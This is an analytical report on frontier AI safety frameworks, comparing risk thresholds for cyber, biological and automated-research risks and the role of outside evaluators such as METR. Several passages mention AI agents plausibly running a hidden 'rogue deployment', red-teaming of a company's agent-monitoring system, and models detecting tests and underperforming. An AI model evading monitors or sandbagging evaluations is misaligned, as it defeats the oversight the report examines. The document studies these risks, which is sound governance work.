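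Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms will be tempted to "have their cake and pollute too" when commitments are voluntary and nobody enforces them. Coglianese and Crum want AI developers to choose their own methods under a legal duty to manage risk, possibly with outside audits and access for regulators. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House accord creates such a duty, and enforcing one would be difficult. Coglianese and Lazer note that a government that can't specify the right technology or result may also struggle to tell whether a firm is managing its risks well.

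### Freedom to learn and freedom to be lax

A developer can use its freedom to improve its tests or to save money, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. For example, a company that drops a test because it is inconvenient can say the test was outdated. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored published frameworks, warns that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" preserve flexibility but may make companies harder to hold to account. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Williams and Freund are broadly positive about Anthropic's new framework but object that the company will be "grading its own homework".

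One reply is that strict promises offer little protection if companies won't keep them. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits. Another reply is that competition can raise standards. Anthropic, for example, has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable. But competition can also lower standards, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check how a particular developer uses its freedom.

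The argument from experimentation also has a weakness, because an industry can learn from different approaches only if developers publish results that others can compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three had gaps, and each included useful details that the others left out. If one developer reports how many attempts it gave a model and another doesn't, a reader can't tell whether a lower score means a less capable model or fewer attempts.

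The industry largely accepts this objection. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that vague terms such as "significant" uplift make it harder to compare companies, and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among its aims. Supporters of choice have little reason to oppose common reporting rules, since each developer could still choose its own thresholds and tests. But some details are unsafe to publish, such as which steps toward a weapon a model can help with. The Forum suggests that developers could share some information about their safeguards privately. This would help developers learn from each other, but the public still couldn't judge from it whether any of them is being lax.

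## The case for common minimum thresholds

Better reporting might reveal that a developer is lax, but it wouldn't protect anyone from that developer's model. This problem is the starting point of the case for common minimum thresholds, measured the same way for every developer.

### Why one developer's safeguards depend on the others

Suppose four developers offer models that could help someone break into computer networks, and each developer's safeguards stop 99% of would-be attackers. A fifth offers an equally capable model with safeguards that stop only half. Attackers who can choose will go to the fifth, so about half of them will get help. If the other four raised their figure to 99.9%, they would barely reduce the number of attackers who get help, and they would probably turn away more legitimate customers.

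Developers concede that uneven protections are a problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly admits that the company's measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

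A lax rival can also change a careful developer's decision. When Google judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if a similarly capable model is already public with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. This can be correct for any single release, because an attacker who already has one unprotected model gains little from a second. But if every developer reasons this way, one lax release lowers the standard for all of them, because each later release seems to add little risk.

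Anterola and colleagues argue that competitive pressure is worse when outsiders can't compare thresholds. A company with a weak threshold and private tests can release models faster while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, who then have to match it or fall behind. If all of them ran the same test under the same conditions, outsiders could at least see if one had a weaker threshold.

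Anthropic favours something close to common minimum thresholds. It would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, and it would like countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. It has also promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It is hard to see how it could gain that confidence without a common way of measuring.

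The argument for common minimum thresholds is strongest for misuse, because an attacker needs only one poorly protected model. It is weaker for a model that sabotages work inside the company that built it, because that company's own controls offer protection whatever its rivals do. The scenario in which one developer pauses while others race ahead was also still hypothetical in July 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it "has not yet arisen".

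### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Supporters of a common minimum threshold need a reason for setting it at a particular level. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from risk tolerance, the amount of risk one is willing to accept. Under such a threshold, for example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than starting from capabilities, since people care about what a model can do mainly because of the harm that could result.

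Suppose a society will accept one additional catastrophic attack every 10,000 years, and ten groups attempt such an attack each year. To stay within that limit, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. The developer has to find the level of ability at which a model would exceed this amount, and set the capability threshold below it.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk estimates to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

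Other industries state how much risk is too much. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. AI has no equivalent, so each developer determines the acceptable level itself, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

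*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends borrowing from the limits that other industries set for accidents with many deaths. But in the survey it cites, the highest rate those industries tolerate for events that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. If ten groups attempted an attack each year, the stricter limit would allow a model to raise each group's chance of success by one in 100 billion, which no test could distinguish from zero. Anyone who borrows a number therefore still has to make a political choice about how much risk to accept.

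### The expected-harm method

Anterola and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to carry out this programme. They begin with their equation for the expected yearly harm from each route to an attack, N × P × h (attempts, chance of success and harm per success). To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the harm that would occur without it and sum over all routes:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

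They then multiply the result by a number, s, that depends on how the developer releases the model:

added harm under a given release = s × added harm under public access

Public access through the developer's own service has an s of 1. If the developer lets anyone download the model, s is 2, because people can copy it, retrain it and remove its safety training. For access limited to trusted customers, s ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for the most capable state-backed attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

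The baseline estimate is that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten routes. In their model, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal account details through fake messages, 10% succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. An AI model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of these succeed, which adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

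Unlike the equation, this calculation includes only the additional attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, the added harm through this route would be $35.2 billion.

Public access to a model at this level adds $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten routes. The table gives the results for other kinds of release and for the low and high ends of the baseline.

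| Kind of release | Baseline of $100bn | Baseline of $500bn | Baseline of $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
| Public access | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Trusted customers only | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | below $0.01bn | below $0.01bn | below $0.01bn |

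Anterola and colleagues compare their damage estimates with $1 billion, the amount in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. Their estimates for public access are all far above that. To bring the $67.9 billion estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public has.

The calculation leaves out defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as fake messages and simple malware, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled 75% of the harm from those crimes, the largest offset the researchers test, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If they cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

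### How much weight the figures can bear

Most of these inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which they call priors. Only the global baseline has an outside source. Anterola and colleagues chose the split among the ten routes to add up to $500 billion, and they set the release multipliers without measurements. The conclusion about trusted access is especially sensitive to these guesses. If the true multipliers were a little over three times as large, the central estimate for trusted customers would also exceed $1 billion.

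The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Only two of the ten routes, attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole nations, cause more than $1 billion of damage in an average successful attack. Using the paper's inputs, the model adds about one such success every 380 years, or roughly $10 million of expected harm a year. The calculation therefore supports concern about a large volume of ordinary crime much more than concern about catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion only as a rough point of reference.

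The dollar figures also cannot show where to set a threshold. With the other routes unchanged, a model that never completed a simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in this calculation, nearly 50 times the reference amount. A rule based on that amount would cover models well below the level the researchers want to regulate. They avoid this problem by using test results to justify their cyber minimum separately.

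### A minimum for cyber attacks

The proposed trigger is a model completing, even once, all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that it reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had finished all the steps. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. GPT-5.5's developer, OpenAI, had a cyber threshold that such results could trigger, but Mythos Preview's developer, Anthropic, did not.

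A threshold of zero is attractive because nobody has to defend choosing 5% over 4% or 6%. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. This condition adds nothing, because a single success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.25%. One successful run is therefore still enough to cross the threshold, which may be acceptable, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck.

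The number of runs is a bigger gap. The proposal requires developers to set this number in advance but doesn't specify a minimum. A developer that chose 10 runs could easily miss a rare success that a developer that chose 50 would find, which is the kind of difference a common minimum is meant to remove.

The computing budget matters for the same reason. Models got up to 59% further when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails within a test's token limit might succeed with more tokens, and a well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at that limit.

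Two leading models had already crossed this line when the proposal came out in July 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore also suggest higher thresholds, for finding unknown software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets. They name a possible test for the first but no score that would count as crossing it, so the minimum they define most clearly is the one these models have already passed.

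### Why biology has no minimum yet

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a defensible minimum threshold for biology. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Models already help a lot with planning, but acquiring, preparing and delivering the material depend on physical access and practical skill. Because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, a large gain in planning may barely change it. A difficult stage limits an attacker less when there are several ways to complete it. For example, two independent ways of acquiring a material, each with a 10% chance of working, give a 19% chance that at least one works.

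Cybersecurity researchers can correct their estimates against a long record of attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have almost nothing to check their estimates against. No existing test combines coverage of every stage of a biological attack, room for better models to score higher, and confirmation by more than one group.

The researchers describe a future minimum threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how unsure they are, and a simulation would combine their answers. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases in success exceeded a preset figure, such as a doubling, and if its help was concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery.

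Using the 90th percentile makes uncertainty count against a release. In Anthropic's virology trial of Opus 4.5, the average uplift was just below the signal of 2, but the 90th percentile would be about 2.4, given ten people per group and a spread of 13 points. The trial still wouldn't have met the condition about stages, because participants only wrote a protocol.

### A minimum for automated AI research

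The minimum threshold for AI research concerns models that speed up the development of further models. A company crosses it when its progress runs at five or more times the trend rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues derived this threshold from the companies' own. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months, and Anthropic's refers to a doubling of speed, which Anterola and colleagues interpret as lasting a year. Five times the normal speed for three months yields 4 × 3 = 12 months of extra progress, and double speed for a year also yields 1 × 12 = 12.

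The measurement would use an index that combines many tests of AI ability, such as the one that the research group Epoch AI maintains:

speed ratio = (rise in score ÷ time between models) ÷ past trend

In Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the trend of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues took from two earlier Claude models. This ratio was below the threshold, and Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it. These numbers are approximate because the researchers read the scores off a published chart.

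This warning would come late. Three months at five times the normal speed equals 15 months of ordinary progress, all of which would have happened before anyone could declare the threshold crossed. The newest model would not yet have contributed to the research, so progress could be even faster in the following months. The period is also measured between release dates, but a company may use a model internally well before releasing it.

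A slower acceleration could stay below the minimum threshold indefinitely. If Anthropic kept up the pace of Mythos Preview for a year, it would gain about 20 months of extra progress, well over the 12 months on which the minimum is based, but the ratio would never reach five. A limit on accumulated extra progress would cover both short, fast accelerations and longer, slower ones.

The index also can't show why progress sped up. A company that bought far more computing power might cross the threshold without automating any research. Anterola and colleagues reply that very fast progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, since defences against every other risk would have less time to adapt.

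### Objections to a common minimum

Critics worry about false precision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article that shares its title with a paper by Koessler and colleagues, warns against copying the numerical limits of aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have long operating records and parts that engineers can test to failure. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also emphasises how new the understanding of AI risk is. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

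Collman and colleagues reply that a developer should put a number on its uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess", and revise it as knowledge improves. They expect that anyone who builds superintelligence will probably cause a disaster, but their point doesn't depend on that belief. Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, so anyone can find out that the verdict on trusted access depends on an unmeasured multiplier, which would be impossible if they had only used a phrase like "meaningful help".

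This reply justifies publishing estimates but not using them to decide whether a model passes, and Koessler and colleagues avoid that step. They also recognise that a developer has an incentive to underestimate its own risk. A common method would reduce this problem only if someone other than the developer chose the inputs.

Another objection is that developers will game a test they know in advance. A company gains if its model fails, so it could use a poor scaffold, leave the model's refusals switched on, or stop after a few runs. For the AI research minimum, it could delay a release to lower the measured speed. Anterola and colleagues would fix the set-up and budget beforehand and have auditors examine unreleased models. Outside testers could also keep several versions of the simulated network secret. These measures would make gaming harder, but they depend on access that developers don't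 have to give. They also don't help if the model detects the test and performs below its ability.

The objection that a minimum may become the norm is harder to answer. A developer that is now stricter than the minimum could relax its standard and claim to meet the one everybody agreed on. This might happen with the AI research minimum, which takes the least demanding reading of three companies' thresholds so that all of them can accept it. It therefore uses a fivefold increase instead of Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic could keep its own threshold, but it could also justify dropping it more easily.

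Supporters can answer that the industry already has a norm, set by its laxest developer. A minimum improves on that if it is stricter than what the laxest developer would otherwise do, even if some careful developers relax their standards. Bank regulators accept a similar tradeoff when they set a floor for the capital requirements that banks calculate themselves. Whether the tradeoff is good for AI depends on how much the careful developers would relax their standards and how much the others would have to tighten theirs, and nobody has measured either.

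A minimum also has to cover every developer of comparably capable models. If six American companies adopted one and a seventh developer elsewhere released an equally capable model for anyone to download, attackers would use that model. The minimum would need enforcement as well. Anterola and colleagues believe that outsiders could already verify part of the cyber minimum by running the simulated attack themselves, but they know of no body that could compel the remaining audits or penalise a developer that ignored the result.

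## The case for free choice with outside checks

Outside checks can begin without agreement on a common minimum or anyone to enforce it. Each developer keeps its own thresholds and tests, and an external evaluator checks whether the tests support the company's claims. The evaluator can read training records, attack details and other material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, so the public gets an informed second opinion on evidence that stays confidential.

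### What an outsider can check

An evaluator can check whether the developer did what its own policy promised, whether the test results support the developer's conclusion, or whether the threshold itself is strict enough that a model just below it would be safe enough.

These checks would examine different aspects of Anthropic's virology trial of Opus 4.5, which found an uplift of 1.97, just short of the signal set at 2. A compliance check would confirm that Anthropic ran the trial and chose the signal beforehand. An evidence check would test whether the trial was large enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold check would examine why Anthropic set the signal at 2.

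| Check | What the evaluator compares | Effect of leaving thresholds to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The developer's actions with its policy | Still works, but a vague policy is hard to break |
| Evidence | Test results with the developer's conclusion | Works if the conclusion is precise |
| Threshold | The threshold with an acceptable level of risk | Fails, because nobody has agreed on that level |

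Vague wording weakens the evidence check, but the threshold check can fail even when the wording is precise. A developer could define its biology threshold as a model that carries out a whole attack alone, and test for that thoroughly. An honest evaluator could then write an accurate, favorable report on both compliance and evidence, even though the public would have very little protection.

Compliance checks are still worth having, because companies can lose track of their own safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the disclosure, links the gap to a worse rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic commissions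 a third-party compliance review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It would catch such a gap only if the reviewer tested the safeguards instead of reading records about them.

### METR's reviews

Much of the practical experience with evidence checks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers February and March of that year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they use those models themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that AI agents inside these companies could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any person knowing, and that they had a motive to try.

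That conclusion doesn't depend on any company's threshold. METR described a danger in its own terms and looked for it at four developers at once, which avoids the problem of differently worded frameworks. But METR's judgement that something is plausible doesn't oblige any of the four to act, and a company could accept the finding and still maintain that it hadn't crossed any of its own thresholds.

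METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) best shows what an evidence check can do. It examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic based that claim mainly on the survey of 16 staff, whose doubtful answers it had followed up.

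Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and some results of its internal monitoring for faster progress. METR found that when staff were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer they could give was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1%. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and in the survey's key table it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". One of the five people Anthropic contacted never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct that statement.

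METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it was automating research. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the months of public use could not have informed the decision to release it.

The review also came close to checking a threshold. METR pointed out that even if people still chose the direction of research, AI could run every experiment and progress could speed up enormously. It therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It could hardly go further without an agreed level of acceptable risk.

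### When the evaluator and the developer read the same threshold

METR faced this difficulty in its next investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main results. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of that number.

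Under Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Progress must be at, or be expected to reach, twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of her colleagues' report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Someone could answer that 1.9 is less than 2, or that the comparison period was unusually slow, a possibility METR itself raised. Eleven weeks of work inside the company narrowed the estimate of how fast it was moving, but the interval still includes 2, so the measurement is compatible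 with either view. The policy has no rule for which way uncertainty should count.

Anthropic's interpretation of its threshold for automated AI research also affects whether it must have an outside review. Its policy requires one only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public risk report omits so much that a reader couldn't judge that conclusion. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, decide whether a report omits that much. The company can therefore avoid a required review by interpreting the threshold so that a model falls short of it.

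Anthropic has gone beyond this duty. It invited METR to review the February report even though it had judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold. The trust can also demand a review, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the August document.

Once the duty applies, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the whole report apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish criticism of the company's conduct. Under the policy, their review covers the information, the reasoning, the redactions and ways to reduce risk. It doesn't have to cover whether the threshold is in the right place, though a reviewer could raise that as a point of disagreement.

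### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would also host evaluators and give them "employee-like access". These evaluators could observe a model during training and question the people building it, instead of testing a finished product.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture six days later. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

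OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose the material OpenAI had removed.

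On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
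| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish what it discovers |

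By early December, both companies had taken steps toward their pledges, but the arrangements were still new. If Apollo's four months began at the signing, they run until mid-March 2027. METR's November findings on Anthropic came from a separate project that began before the pledge.

### Who picks the evaluator

In all these arrangements, the company under review chose or invited its reviewer. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

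METR looks better placed. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's published findings are the best evidence in its favour. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and concluded in November that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

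An evaluator that takes no money still needs the company's permission to return, and a company that disliked METR's findings could invite someone else next time. Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. That would remove the pressure created by fees, but companies could still replace evaluators unless whoever ran the fund also chose them.

### What the evaluator may see and publish

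Critics of OpenAI's programme argue that it gives assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

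Lack of access to messages and interviews probably hurts compliance checks most. An evaluator can use a test log to check whether a result supports a conclusion, but may need a candid engineer to learn that someone skipped a safeguard. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

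Outside evaluations can also be limited in depth. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Even when outside reviewers have wide access, the public may have little to examine. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious because faster rivals would add to the risk METR was studying.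 But the public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and METR considered that reliance greater than ideal.

### What the evaluator measures against

Specialists told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside test conditions. Because there is no accepted method, two competent evaluators could disagree about the same developer, and the developer could choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

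Defenders of outside checks can reply that repeated reviews create standards case by case. METR's work offers some support. In May it distrusted a staff survey that made a model look less capable. In the autumn, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence too, even though it suggested a more capable model. A later evaluator could adopt the same rule for staff surveys. Terms of access can also improve with repeated reviews. The evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot weren't allowed to reveal the company's redactions, while Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

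Nobody has to follow these precedents, and most come from one evaluator working with companies that volunteered. They also concern what counts as good evidence rather than how much risk is acceptable. More reviews might produce firm rules on sample sizes, survey wording and redactions, but an evaluator could still only offer an opinion on whether a doubling of research speed, or of an attacker's chance of success, is too much. If a government or another public body set a limit on acceptable risk, evaluators could check a developer's threshold against it, even if the developer kept full control of its tests.

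## Whether the frameworks and their thresholds differ

The more developers' thresholds differ, the more a public limit on risk would change. Their framework documents differ widely. Their thresholds are fairly similar for biology but very different for cybersecurity, where one leading developer has none.

### What the documents contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that 12 companies had published by December 2025 and records which of nine elements each contains. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so METR's list leaves out eight of them.

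| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
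| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The frameworks of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. Every company has a procedure for changing its framework, but only eight describe when they would stop developing a model. The least common element is an intention to draw out a model's full ability in tests, even though capability thresholds depend on it.

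METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. It counted both Magic and xAI as having capability thresholds, although Magic calls its own "high-level, illustrative" and xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". The count therefore understates how much the nine companies with thresholds differ. It is also out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions METR used.

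*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers then combined the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%. Anthropic scored 34%, and the other 20 points come from criteria on which another company did better. The frameworks therefore have different strengths, which a ranking by total score does not show. The composite score is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of 12 scores on each criterion also selects those that graders set too generously.

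| Part of the framework | Median | Composite | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established practice from other industries and a few have. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The gap is narrowest in analysing and evaluating risks, which includes risk tolerance and thresholds, mainly because no company does this well. Even the composite scores only 39% there.

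SaferAI scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do. A company may test its models more thoroughly than its framework requires, or it may ignore the framework. SaferAI cautions that it assessed whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that the scoring involved judgement. It published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so others can check them.

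Cohere probably scored low partly because SaferAI's criteria concern catastrophes, while Cohere's framework, as METR notes, emphasises the risks of particular uses. The low score doesn't show that Cohere handles those risks badly.

### The thresholds side by side

The next table compares Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, April 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework.

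| Threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to attackers with low or medium resources that creates a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
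| Biology and chemistry, higher | A well-resourced team can develop and use a novel weapon without the rare specialist it would otherwise need | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can make a regulated or novel one without human help | Help to the same attackers that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber, lower | None | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | None |
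| Cyber, higher | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a goal alone | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research, lower | None | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |
| AI research, higher | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Automates the work of any team improving AI, at about the same cost |

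### Biology and chemistry

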